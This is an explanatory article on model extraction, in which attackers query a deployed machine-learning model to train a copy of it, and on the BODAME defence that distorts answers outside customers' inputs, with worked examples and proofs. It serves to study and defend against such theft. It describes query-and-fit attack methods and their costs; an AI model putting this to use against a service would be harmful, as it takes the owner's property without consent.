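# Defending a model against an attacker who trains a copy of it: why the overlap between the attacker's and the customers' inputs matters

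## Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction, which researchers also call model stealing, means using a machine-learning model's answers to build a copy of it. A company trains a model, keeps it on its own servers, and lets customers send inputs and read outputs, usually for a fee per request. Outsiders cannot see the training data or the parameters, which are the numbers set during training. But each answer gives them a little information about how the model behaves, and someone who collects enough answers can train a second model to give the same ones. When the copy is a language model trained on another model's text, this is usually called distillation. AI companies reported distillation campaigns in 2026.

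The obvious motive for copying a model is money, since a copy lets the attacker stop paying for queries or undercut the original service. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, add a second motive, reconnaissance. Attackers with a copy on their own machine can search at leisure for inputs that fool the original.

### Ask, record, fit

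*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes the attack for image classifiers in two steps. The attacker first sends a set of inputs to the model and records its answers, then picks a type of model and trains it on the recorded pairs. This training differs from ordinary machine learning only in that the labels come from the model under attack. A loss function measures the gap between the copy's answer and the recorded one, and an algorithm adjusts the copy's parameters to make the average loss as small as it can. For numerical answers, a common loss is the squared difference. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats this as the standard setting.

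Take a model that estimates monthly rent from floor area by a straight line, $f(x) = 300 + 12x$, with $x$ in square metres. The attacker knows that the model is a straight line but not which one. It asks about 50 square metres and gets 900, then about 100 and gets 1,500. The rent rose by 600 over 50 square metres, so the slope is 12, and 900 − 12 × 50 leaves 300 for the intercept. Minimising a loss leads to the same place. For a candidate line $a + bx$ the total squared error on the two answers is

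$$(900 - a - 50b)^2 + (1500 - a - 100b)^2,$$

which reaches zero at $a = 300$, $b = 12$ and nowhere else. The copy is now exact for every flat, including sizes the attacker never asked about. Two things made that possible: the attacker guessed the right family of models, and both answers were true.

Real services have been nearly as easy to copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked logistic regression, a widely used classifier that computes a weighted sum of an input's $d$ features, adds a constant, and converts the result to a probability. If the service returns that probability, the attacker can reverse the conversion to get a linear equation in $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ answers suffice if their equations are linearly independent. Across their datasets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which cost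 less than ten cents at Google's prices of the time. On Amazon's service, they used 650 queries in 70 seconds to copy a handwritten-digit model that they had trained themselves to stand in for a victim's.

Neural networks are harder to solve with algebra, so the attacker instead minimises the loss step by step. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to reach 99.96% agreement with the original on test data.

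### Faithful copies and accurate copies

What counts as a good copy depends on what the attacker wants. *Fidelity* is the rate at which the copy agrees with the original, mistakes included, and *task accuracy* is the rate at which the copy is correct. If an image classifier labels a photograph of a wolf "husky", a copy with high fidelity also answers "husky", while a copy with high task accuracy answers "wolf". Jagielski and colleagues drew this distinction and described a third, harder goal called functional equivalence, where the copy agrees with the original on every possible input, as the rent copy does.

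A copy's accuracy can differ from its rate of agreement with the original model. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and copied it with 45,000 queries. The original classified 93.6% of the test images correctly and the copy 96.7%, but the two agreed on only 93.5% of the images. Unlike the original, the copy started from parameters already trained on a larger public image collection. It matched 98% of the original's correct answers and 21% of its errors.

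Errors are hard to copy partly because training involves chance. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the victim's exact training set, and fidelity still reached only about 93.4% on a dataset of clothing images. The limit varies, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments a more accurate original allowed fidelity of 96.8%. These results suggest that a copy made by training will rarely be perfect, even without a defence.

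*BODAME* (Bilevel Optimization for Defense Against Model Extraction; Mori, Nitanda and Takeda, 2021) formulates the problem of misleading a copy mathematically. It assumes that the attacker wants fidelity, meaning a copy whose outputs match the model's, and it scores the defence by how far the copy ends up from the owner's model. This is a limitation for an owner who worries about competitors, because a copy that differs from the original by correcting its errors counts as a success for the defender, even though it would serve a rival well.

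### Three models and two sets of inputs

The *true model* $f$ is the model the owner wants to protect. The *released model* $g$ answers queries, and without a defence it is $f$ itself. The *copy* $h$ is the model the attacker fits to $g$'s answers. Many papers call the attacker's copy the "surrogate", but Mori and colleagues use that word for the released model.

There are also two sources of inputs. Customers' inputs follow a distribution $Q$, which fixes how often each kind of input turns up, and the attacker's queries follow a distribution $P$. With $\ell$ for the loss, the attacker picks $h$ to minimise

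$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}\,[\,\ell(g(X), h(X))\,].$$

In words: draw an input the way the attacker draws them, measure the gap between the released model's answer and the copy's, and average over all such draws. The owner cares about a different average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\,[\,\ell(f(X), h(X))\,],$$

the copy's error against the true model on the inputs that customers send. The attacker can push the first quantity to zero and still do badly on the second, either because $g$ differs from $f$ or because $P$ differs from $Q$. A defence of this type needs both.

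The first way $P$ and $Q$ can differ is in their *supports*. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set of inputs that has probability 1. Loosely, it is the region inputs can come from, regardless of how often they come from each part of it. If customers of the rent model ask about flats of every size from 30 to 80 square metres, the support of $Q$ is that interval, whether most of them ask about 40 or about 75.

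Now put the attacker's interval next to it. If the attacker also asks about 30 to 80 square metres, the supports coincide. If it asks about 60 to 150, they overlap between 60 and 80, and the attacker never sees how the model treats small flats. If it asks about 100 to 200, they lie apart. (An attacker who asks about everything from 20 to 200 covers all the customers' inputs and more besides, and for the defender that is much like the first case.)

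In the last arrangement, the owner could use the gap between the customers' inputs and the attacker's to mislead the attacker. The released model could answer truthfully up to 80 square metres but give some false answers from 100 upwards. Suppose it answers 1,500 for 100 square metres, which is correct, and 2,100 for 200, where the correct answer is 2,700. The attacker fits a straight line to those two answers and gets $h(x) = 900 + 6x$. For a flat of 50 square metres, the copy predicts 1,200, a third more than the true 900, although no customer received a wrong answer. This defence depends on the gap, since where the supports coincide, any false answer that reaches the attacker could reach a customer too.

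False answers outside the customers' region can also make copying take more queries without preventing it. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a classifier whose boundary is the line $y = \alpha x$, on which only inputs with $x$ between 20 and 80 matter. The attacker may query anywhere from 0 to 100 but doesn't know where this useful region begins or ends. If the owner leaves the boundary straight, the attacker has one number to find. If the owner bends it once on each side of the useful region, the attacker has five numbers to find and needs at least six queries. If the owner bends it twice on each side, the attacker has nine numbers to find and needs at least ten queries.

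Nobody can write down the supports for photographs or text. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and it is not obvious whether random web images "overlap" with the bird photographs that customers upload. The interval picture helps explain the logic of the problem but is of little use for measuring overlap.

### Why the attacker asks about other things

The examples matter because attackers often can't query with the same kind of inputs that customers use. The training data are private and may be the most expensive part of the product, and an attacker who already had them, with labels, would seldom need to steal the model. So attackers use inputs that are easy to get, or generate their own. In the attack by Orekondy and colleagues, the attacker knows neither the victim's training images nor what the output classes mean, and sends random public photographs. Chandrasekaran,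 Chaudhuri and colleagues point out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2019) that an attacker may even query inputs that have zero probability of occurring in ordinary use.

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. The attacker had images unrelated to the victim's task in 49% of the papers, the victim's original data in 33%, artificial images in 27% and different images from the same domain in 18% (some papers tried more than one). In the team's own experiments, copies had lower fidelity when the attacker lacked the original images. Each copy of their most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier used 45,000 queries, and fidelity reached 95.4% with the original images, 91.8% with related ones and 74.0% with images made by an image generator.

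An attacker without realistic inputs does far worse. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input to a CIFAR-10 model has a 0.00001% chance of falling among realistic ones, and they put one attack that uses only synthetic inputs at 20 million queries. In their experiments, access to realistic inputs mattered more to the attacker's success than any clever method of choosing queries.

However, a mismatch between the attacker's and the customers' inputs protects the model only if the owner builds a defence that uses it. Orekondy and colleagues trained copies that performed well using random images from a different distribution, and estimated that a reasonable copy of one commercial image service could cost as little as $30. As the rent example shows, if the model answers truthfully and follows the same rule everywhere, an attacker can learn that rule even from inputs unlike the customers'.

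The relevant gap is between the attacker's queries and the customers' inputs, which need not resemble the private training set. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images without access to that data, using 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a public collection. They judged the copy by how well it classified ImageNet images, so the attacker's queries came from the same collection as the test inputs.

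### From spam filters to a planned defence

Owners can respond in three ways. They can monitor incoming queries and block or slow down accounts that look like attackers. They can alter the answers, by rounding them, adding noise or serving a different model, so that a model trained on them learns something wrong. Or they can plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that a copy is meant to inherit, and later use it to prove that someone else's model is stolen. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classes both monitoring and watermarking as detection, which on its own reveals a theft but doesn't prevent it.

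Altering the model's answers is meant to make the copy worse, but customers receive the same altered answers. Mild alterations may not degrade the copy much. Tramèr and colleagues considered a service that withheld its probabilities and returned only labels. Their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of the input space.

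The idea of learning a model through queries is older than commercial prediction services. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who can send test messages to a filter and see which ones it blocks. The spammer takes a blocked message and one that gets through, and changes the features of one into those of the other step by step until the verdict flips. The feature that flipped it must carry weight in the filter. Further searches then recover the relative weights of a linear filter with continuous features to any desired precision, in a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The spammer's aim was to find a good message that the filter lets through, "not to perfectly model the classifier". Eleven years later, once companies had begun to sell predictions by the query, Tramèr and colleagues made copying the model the goal, and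 most of the literature dates from then. Work on attacks came first, and work on defences began to catch up from about 2018.

Most of those early answer-altering defences perturbed each reply as it was sent, without calculating what the attacker would learn from training on the altered replies. In March 2021, Mori and colleagues included the attacker's training in the defender's calculation. Their defender chooses the released model so that the best copy anyone can fit to it is as far as possible from the true model, while keeping the average error in customers' answers within a fixed limit.

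## The defender's optimisation problem and how it is solved

In symbols, the problem that Mori and colleagues set the defender is

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\,[\,\ell(f(X),h_g(X))\,]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad h_g=\arg\min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\,[\,\ell(g(X),h(X))\,],$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\,[\,\ell(f(X),g(X))\,]\le\varepsilon .$$

The first line is the divergence, the copy's error on customers' inputs. The second is the attacker's training problem, whose solution $h_g$ depends on $g$. The third keeps $g$ within the fidelity budget $\varepsilon$. (Each line may use a different loss, but the cases below all use squared error.)

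The true model always meets the budget, so if the attacker behaves as the second line describes, the best $g$ does at least as well as no defence. The budget limits only the average squared error, so with $\varepsilon = 0.04$, one customer in a hundred could receive an answer with a squared error of 4 if the other ninety-nine received exact answers.

### Leader and follower

This is a bilevel problem. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) defines this as an optimisation problem with a second optimisation problem among its constraints. To evaluate a candidate $g$, the defender must first work out which copy the attacker would train on it.

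Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, traces the idea to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market with two companies, where a leader sets its output knowing how a follower will react. In Salas's example, anticipating the rival raises the leader's profit by an eighth and cuts the follower's by 44%, compared with a market where neither company anticipates the other. In BODAME, the defender is the leader and commits to $g$, which the attacker then queries to fit a copy. Salas adds that such a problem can also be read as the leader's alone, with the follower's problem describing how the leader expects the follower to behave. That reading suits BODAME, because a real attacker need not behave as the defender expects.

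Writing $h_g = \arg\min$ assumes that there is a single best copy. Often there are several, especially when $P$ leaves out inputs that customers send, because two copies can then give the same answers to every query but different answers to customers' inputs. The defender's problem has no definite value until we specify which of the tied copies the attacker ends up with. The optimistic convention breaks ties in favour of the leader, here the defender, so the attacker gets the tied copy furthest from the truth. A cautious defender would prefer the pessimistic convention, which breaks ties against the defender, but Pujara and Sinha explain that this in effect adds a third level to the problem. Mori and colleagues avoid the choice by making assumptions about the attacker's training that leave only one possible copy.

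Bilevel problems are also hard to solve. Most are NP-hard, even when all the functions are linear, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. An exact solution therefore needs some special structure, which a very small example can show.

### An example with one number

Suppose the true model prices deliveries at 1 euro per kilometre and customers only ask about deliveries of 1 kilometre, so the true answer is always 1. The released model charges $t$ euros per kilometre, and customers see the answer $t$. If the budget limits the squared error to $(t-1)^2 \le 0.04$, the defender can choose any $t$ from 0.8 to 1.2.

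The attacker asks only about deliveries of 3 kilometres, hears $3t$, and fits the simplest possible copy, a flat charge. The copy therefore answers $3t$ to everything, including the customers' question. More generally, let the copy's answer on customers' inputs be $s$ times $t$. The defender's problem is then

$$\max_t\ (st-1)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (t-1)^2\le 0.04 .$$

With $s = 3$ and no defence, the copy answers 3 and its squared error is 4. The defender's best choice is $t = 1.2$, which raises the copy's answer to 3.6 and its error to 6.76. With $s = 1$, as when the attacker also asks about 1 kilometre, the copy's error is $(t-1)^2$, which is the quantity the budget limits to 0.04.

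For any positive $s$, the largest error the defender can cause is $(|s-1| + 0.2s)^2$. The first term is the error the copy would make without the defence, and the second is the defender's permitted distortion of 0.2, multiplied by $s$. Most of the 6.76 comes from the first term, because the attacker chose a kind of copy that was wrong for its data, and the defence made the resulting error worse. If the attacker had fitted a rate per kilometre, it would have recovered $t$ from the same 3-kilometre query, and $s$ would have been 1.

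### Kernel models: an exact solution

Mori and colleagues find an exact solution when the copy's answers depend linearly on the released model's parameters, as $st$ does on $t$. This is the case for kernel models. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel model predicts by adding up an input's similarities to a stored set of inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The true model stores its $M$ training inputs and has weights $\theta^*$. The released model keeps the same kernel and stored inputs but has different weights, $\theta$, so the defender has $M$ numbers to choose.

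The attacker sends $n$ queries and fits a kernel model of its own, possibly with a different kernel, by ridge regression. This method minimises the squared error plus a penalty on complicated functions, whose strength is a number $\lambda$. The penalty removes the ties: for any $\lambda > 0$, as *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) shows, exactly one function is best. Its weights are

$$w(\theta)=(K_1+\lambda I)^{-1}K_2\,\theta ,$$

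where $K_1$ holds the similarities among the attacker's queries and $K_2\theta$ lists the released model's answers to them. (BODAME's general statement averages the attacker's loss over the queries, and for an averaged loss the textbook formula has $n\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$. This only rescales $\lambda$, but with 300 queries it does so by a factor of 300.)

Let $K_3$ be the matrix of similarities between customers' inputs and the attacker's queries. The copy's answers to customers are then $\tilde A\theta$, with $\tilde A = K_3(K_1+\lambda I)^{-1}K_2$. The matrix $\tilde A$ has the same role as $s$. The defender can compute it in advance and use it in place of the attacker's optimisation.

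Nobody knows $Q$ exactly, so the defender replaces the averages over $Q$ with averages over sampled customers' inputs, $m$ of them for the objective and $m'$ for the budget:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \tfrac1m\|\tilde A\theta-f_1\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac1{m'}\|K_4\theta-f_2\|^2\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ list the true model's answers on the two samples, and $K_4\theta$ lists the released model's answers on the second sample. Both the objective and the single constraint are quadratic in $\theta$.

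It helps to measure everything from the true weights. Write $\delta = \theta - \theta^*$ for the defender's change and $r = \tilde A\theta^* - f_1$ for the errors that a copy of the unaltered model would make. Since $f_2 = K_4\theta^*$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\ \tfrac1m\|r+\tilde A\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^\top B\,\delta\le\varepsilon,\qquad B=\tfrac1{m'}K_4^\top K_4 .$$

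As in the delivery example, part of the copy's error would exist without the defence, and the defender adds the rest. Let $D_0$ be the undefended divergence, and let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which a change in customers' answers can be magnified in the copy's answers to customers. By the triangle inequality, the defended divergence is at most $(\sqrt{D_0}+\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})^2$. The delivery example reaches this limit, with $D_0 = 4$, $\sigma = 3$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon = 0.2$. The defence is therefore worth having when $\sigma$ is large, which depends on where the attacker's queries lie and how the copy generalises from them to customers' inputs.

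The remaining difficulty is that the problem is non-convex. The objective is bowl-shaped, and the defender wants its highest point, which lies on the edge of the permitted region. That edge can have several local peaks. In the one-number problem with $s = 1.1$, for example, the copy's error is 0.0144 at $t = 0.8$ and 0.1024 at $t = 1.2$, but a defender who started at $t = 0.85$ and always moved uphill would finish at 0.8.

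With a single quadratic constraint there is a way to recognise the global optimum without comparing the peaks. The task is a form of the trust-region subproblem, which asks for the minimum of a quadratic function inside an ellipsoid. Turn the maximum into a minimum by changing signs, and write the objective as $\tfrac12\delta^\top\hat A\delta+\hat a^\top\delta$, with $\hat A = -\tfrac2m\tilde A^\top\tilde A$ and $\hat a = -\tfrac2m\tilde A^\top r$. According to the theorem that Jia and Wang (2021), in *A comparison of eigenvalue-based algorithms and the generalized Lanczos trust-region algorithm*, set out, a permitted $\delta$ is a global solution if and only if some number $\mu \ge 0$ satisfies

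$$(\hat A+\mu B)\,\delta=-\hat a,\qquad \mu\,(\varepsilon-\delta^\top B\delta)=0,\qquad \hat A+\mu B\succeq 0 .$$

The last condition requires that, once $\mu B$ is added, the function does not curve downwards in any direction. In the delivery example, $\hat A = -18$, $\hat a = -12$ and $B = 1$. The choice $\delta = 0.2$ satisfies the conditions with $\mu = 78$, because $(-18+78)\times 0.2 = 12 = -\hat a$ and $-18+78 = 60 \ge 0$. The choice $\delta = -0.2$ would need $\mu = -42$, which fails the last condition because $-18-42 = -60 < 0$.

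To find $\mu$ and $\delta$, BODAME uses a 2017 result by Adachi, Iwata, Nakatsukasa and Takeda, the last of whom is also one of BODAME's authors. They proved that both come out of a single generalised eigenvalue problem, in which one looks for numbers $\alpha$ and vectors $z$ such that multiplying $z$ by one matrix gives $\alpha$ times the result of multiplying it by another:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-B&\hat A\\ \hat A&-\hat a\hat a^\top/\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}z_1\\z_2\end{pmatrix}=\alpha\begin{pmatrix}0&B\\B&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}z_1\\z_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

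The smallest eigenvalue $\alpha$ equals $-\mu$, and its $z_1$ points along the best $\delta$, up to sign. The defender scales $z_1$ to use the whole budget, uses $\hat a$ and $z_2$ to choose its sign, and adds the result to $\theta^*$. In the delivery example, the eigenvalues are 42 and −78, and −78 gives $\delta = 0.2$ and $t = 1.2$.

The running time of this algorithm grows as $M^3$, where $M$ is the number of training examples, so ten times as many examples take about a thousand times as long.

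The formula fails in what optimisation researchers call the hard case, which includes $\hat a = 0$. If the undefended copy is already exact on customers' inputs, $r$ is zero, so $\hat a = 0$ and $\delta$ and $-\delta$ do equally well. In the delivery example with $s = 1$, for instance, $t = 0.8$ and $t = 1.2$ tie at 0.04. Jia and Wang describe the hard case as rare in practice. Mori and colleagues give a separate procedure for it, and also suggest adding a little noise to $\hat a$ to break the tie, though this may miss the exact optimum.

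The method also requires $B$ to be positive definite, meaning that every change of weights alters at least one sampled customer's answer. This takes at least $M$ sampled inputs. With fewer, some change of weights would leave every sampled answer unchanged. If that change also affected the copy, the calculation would not limit its size, and customers outside the sample could receive very wrong answers.

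### Neural networks: differentiating through the attacker's training

For a neural network there is no formula for the best copy. BODAME's second algorithm therefore replaces the best copy with the one that the attacker would have after $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent. In each step this method takes a small batch of queries and moves the copy's weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch:

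$$w_{j+1}=w_j-\eta_j\,\nabla_w L_j(w_j,\theta)=\Phi_j(w_j,\theta).$$

The released model's weights $\theta$ appear in the loss $L_j$ because $g$ supplies the answers that the copy is trained to match. If the starting weights $w_0$, the batches and the step sizes $\eta_j$ are fixed, the final weights $w_T$ are an explicit, though very long, function of $\theta$. Writing the training out as this function is called unrolling, and it lets the defender work out how a small change in $\theta$ would alter the finished copy.

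Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, derived the calculation for a different purpose, tuning settings such as the learning rate. Let $Z_j$ be the matrix of derivatives of $w_j$ with respect to $\theta$. A change in $\theta$ affects the next step directly, through the answers, and indirectly, through the weights that earlier steps produced. The chain rule adds the two effects:

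$$Z_{j+1}=\frac{\partial\Phi_j}{\partial w}\,Z_j+\frac{\partial\Phi_j}{\partial\theta},\qquad Z_0=0 .$$

After the last step, the defender multiplies $Z_T^\top$ by the gradient of the divergence with respect to the copy's weights. The result is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make the copy worse.

In the delivery example, suppose the attacker starts from a flat charge of $w_0 = 0$ and uses a step size of 0.05. Each step gives $w_{j+1} = 0.9w_j + 0.3t$, so $Z_1 = 0.3$ and $Z_2 = 0.9\times0.3+0.3 = 0.57$, and $Z_j$ approaches 3 with more steps. After two steps the copy's charge is only $0.57t$, well below the true price. At $t = 1$ the gradient is $2(0.57-1)\times 0.57 \approx -0.49$, so the defender should lower $t$. The best value within the budget is 0.8, compared with 1.2 against an attacker who trains to the end.

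The matrix $Z$ has a column for each number the defender can vary. Franceschi and colleagues recommend this forward calculation when there are few such numbers, for instance a learning rate and a momentum term. In BODAME, the numbers are the weights of the released model. If $g$ and $h$ each had a million weights, $Z$ would have a trillion entries. A backward version gives the same gradient without $Z$ but has to store every intermediate state of the copy, which is manageable for a short training run. Mori and colleagues used the forward version and trained only the final layers of both networks in their experiments.

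The budget needs its own device, because a step that harms the copy may also harm customers too much. Mori and colleagues add a logarithmic barrier to the objective,

$$\lambda_c\,\log\bigl(\varepsilon-L_c(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $L_c$ is the released model's average error on the sampled customers' inputs. As $L_c$ approaches $\varepsilon$, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity and pushes the search back. The search must start strictly inside the budget, and the true model, with an error of zero, is a suitable starting point if $g$ has the same architecture as $f$. Whenever a step would overshoot, the algorithm halves it until the new weights are inside. It checks the whole customer sample each time, since a random batch could pass by luck. The barrier costs a little divergence. In the delivery example with $s = 3$ and $\lambda_c = 0.1$, the search settles at about $t = 1.194$, where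 the copy's error is 6.66 instead of 6.76.

With neural networks, the defender is no longer guaranteed to find a global optimum. Gradient ascent can stop at a lower peak, as in the example with $s = 1.1$. It can also fail to start, because the gradient at the true model is zero if the undefended copy matches that model exactly on customers' inputs.

The copy after $T$ steps may not resemble the best copy. *Far-HO* (2018), which describes a software package for such problems, warns that the weights after a chosen number of steps may not even approximately minimise the training loss. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions under which the solutions of the $T$-step problem converge to those of the original one as $T$ grows. The main ones are that the inner problem has a single best solution for every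 choice the leader could make, and that training approaches it at a uniform rate. Ridge regression can satisfy these conditions, but the training loss of a neural network is non-convex and usually has many minima. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) warns that unrolling may not solve the global bilevel problem when the inner training is non-convex.

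The exact problem may not have a well-behaved solution. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (2023) gives an example in which the leader picks $x$ to minimise $x^2+y^2$, and the follower picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $xy$. The follower picks 0 if $x$ is slightly positive and 1 if it is slightly negative, so the leader's objective jumps from about 0 to about 1. The follower's problem here is convex but not strongly convex (its objective doesn't curve upwards by some minimum amount everywhere). Most algorithms with proven convergence assume either strong convexity or a related condition, according to *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026).

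The unrolled problem may be the more realistic of the two in one respect. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) objects that a follower would need unlimited computing power to find the global minimum of a non-convex function. Real attackers run an optimiser for a limited time, and if the defender knew exactly how they ran it, the unrolled training would predict their copy correctly.

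Both algorithms return a released model whose average error on the sampled customers' inputs is at most $\varepsilon$, whether or not the search found the best model.

### What the defender has to know

Both algorithms simulate the attacker, so the defender needs whatever goes into the simulation.

| | Kernel copy | Network copy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's inputs | all $n$ queries | all $n$ queries, and which ones go into each batch |
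| Loss | squared error and the penalty strength $\lambda$ | the training loss |
| Model | the attacker's kernel | the architecture |
| Starting weights | not needed | $w_0$ |
| Update rule | not needed | every step size and the number of steps |

The last two rows show how each algorithm arrives at a single copy when several are equally good. The kernel algorithm selects one with the ridge penalty, and the network algorithm reaches one through its starting weights and update rule.

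The defender has to choose $g$ before the attacker sends any queries, but the calculation requires knowing those queries. In Mori and colleagues' experiments, the same released model also misled copies trained on fresh queries from the same distribution, which partly relaxes this requirement. The defender would still need to know that distribution.

They acknowledge that they assume more than earlier work did, but argue that the assumption seems unavoidable in an adversarial setting and that studying it will "shed light on the limits of the defense against model extraction". This argument works well for negative results, because a defender who knows everything about an attacker can do at least as well against that attacker as one who has to guess. If the fully informed defender fails, the others fail too. A success under full knowledge is much weaker evidence that less informed defenders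 would succeed, because it may depend on that knowledge.

In the delivery example, a defender who expects the attacker to stop after two steps releases $t = 0.8$. If the attacker instead trains until the copy fits, the copy's charge is $3\times0.8 = 2.4$, with a squared error of 1.96. The error would have been 4 without any defence, so the defender has helped the attacker by misjudging when training would stop.

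*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two-level problem but trains against altered versions of the defender's own data, because the defender has no access to the attacker's.

### What "worst case" means here

Since the attacker in BODAME fits the best copy it can, it is easy to take the solution for protection against the worst possible attacker. The problem is narrower than that. Write $D(g,P)$ for the divergence when the attacker's inputs follow $P$. BODAME solves

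$$\max_g\ D(g,P)\quad\text{for one known }P,$$

whereas protection against every attacker in some set $\mathcal P$ of possible input distributions would require

$$\max_g\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ D(g,P).$$

In the second problem, the attacker chooses $P$ and so could send the same queries as customers. BODAME also fixes the kind of model the attacker trains and the loss used to train it.

BODAME also defines the best copy narrowly, as the one that best fits the released model, and assumes the attacker never suspects that the answers are distorted. In the delivery example, the best-fitting copy charges 3.6. An attacker who distrusted the answers and halved the copy's prices would charge 1.8, which fits $g$ less well but reduces the squared error against $f$ from 6.76 to 0.64. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the copier more freedom by modelling a contest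 between a language model that must stay useful and a student that adapts its training.

In BODAME, the worst case is the most faithful copy of $g$ that one particular attacker could train from one known source of inputs. Other attackers' copies can have errors above or below the optimal value. With $t = 1.2$, the copy trained by the attacker the defender planned for has an error of 6.76. An attacker who asks about 5 kilometres and fits a flat charge gets an error of 25, and one who asks about 1 kilometre gets 0.04.

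## When the attacker's inputs cover the customers' inputs

In the delivery example, an attacker who asked the customers' question had a squared error of 0.04, the same error the defender was willing to give customers. Theorem 1 of BODAME generalises this by showing that if $P$ and $Q$ have the same support, then under some conditions the divergence cannot exceed the fidelity budget $\varepsilon$, whatever the true model is.

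Mori and colleagues make three assumptions besides equal supports. The attacker's loss is never negative and is zero only when two answers are equal, as with squared error. The defender measures the budget and the divergence with the same loss. The released model and the copy come from the same family of functions. The proof has four steps.

1. The attacker could choose $h = g$, since the families are the same, and its loss would be zero. So zero is the minimum.
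2. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if the numbers are zero with probability 1. So any best copy has $h_g(X) = g(X)$ with probability 1 when $X$ follows $P$.
3. Because the supports are equal, $h_g(X) = g(X)$ with probability 1 when $X$ follows $Q$ too.
4. The copy's answers to customers are therefore the released model's answers, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[\ell(f(X),h_g(X))]=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[\ell(f(X),g(X))]\le\varepsilon .$$

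### Equal supports are not quite enough

Step 3 has a gap, because two distributions can spread over the same region without sharing a single input. Let $P$ assign probability 1/2 to the first rational number in some list of the rationals between 0 and 1, 1/4 to the second, and so on. Every interval contains rationals, so the support of $P$ is all of $[0,1]$. The uniform distribution $Q$ on $[0,1]$ has the same support, but a draw from $Q$ is rational with probability zero.

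Suppose the released model returns $f(x) + 1000$ when $x$ is rational and $f(x)$ otherwise. Customers receive the true answer with probability 1, so the defender uses none of the budget. The attacker sees only false answers, and the copy $f + 1000$ fits them perfectly but has a squared error of a million on customers' inputs. If the family contains all these functions, every premise of the theorem holds but its conclusion fails.

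No real service behaves like this, and either of two extra conditions makes the proof work. The first is that $g$ and $h$ are continuous. The set of inputs where they differ is then open, and an open set with probability zero under $P$ lies outside $P$'s support, so the two models agree everywhere on that support. Gaussian-kernel models and neural networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, but a service that returns only labels is not, because the label jumps at the decision boundary. For such a service one can instead assume that $Q$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $P$, which means that any set of inputs with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. The set where $g$ and $h$ differ has probability zero under $P$, so it also has probability zero under $Q$. This condition rules out the example, where the irrationals have probability 0 under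 $P$ and 1 under $Q$.

With either repair, the proof doesn't require the two supports to be equal. If the models are continuous, the proof needs only coverage, meaning that the customers' support lies inside the attacker's. Absolute continuity already implies coverage. Any queries the attacker makes outside the customers' support don't affect the argument.

Coverage matters because several copies can tie for best. If the attacker's family contains $g$, then $g$ is always one of the best copies, even when the attacker has never sent an input resembling a customer's. So if ties are broken against the defender, the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ for every $P$. But without coverage, the attacker can't tell which of the tied copies is $g$.

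### The other premises

The families need not be identical, as long as the attacker's contains the released model. If it doesn't, the copy's error can exceed $\varepsilon$ even on shared inputs. Suppose customers and the attacker ask equally often about deliveries of 1 and 3 kilometres, the true price is 1 euro per kilometre, and the attacker fits a flat charge. Without a defence, the copy charges 2 euros and has an average squared error of 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the defender can add 0.2 euros to both prices. The copy then charges 2.2 euros, and its average squared error is $(1.2^2 + 0.8^2)/2 = 1.04$.

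The attacker caused nearly all of that error. When the error is squared error, $P = Q$, and the attacker fits a family such as flat charges, straight lines or polynomials up to a fixed degree, fitting is an orthogonal projection. Pythagoras's theorem then limits the defended divergence to $D_0 + \varepsilon$, where $D_0$ is the undefended divergence. The defence therefore adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the copy's error, which is also the most error it may add for customers.

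The divergence can also exceed the budget when the two are measured with different losses. Suppose a classifier's true probability is 0.95 and the released model returns 0.55. If the budget counts only changed labels, this change uses none of it, yet a copy that reproduces the released probability is off by 0.4. The copy still gets the label right, so the defender has protected only the probabilities.

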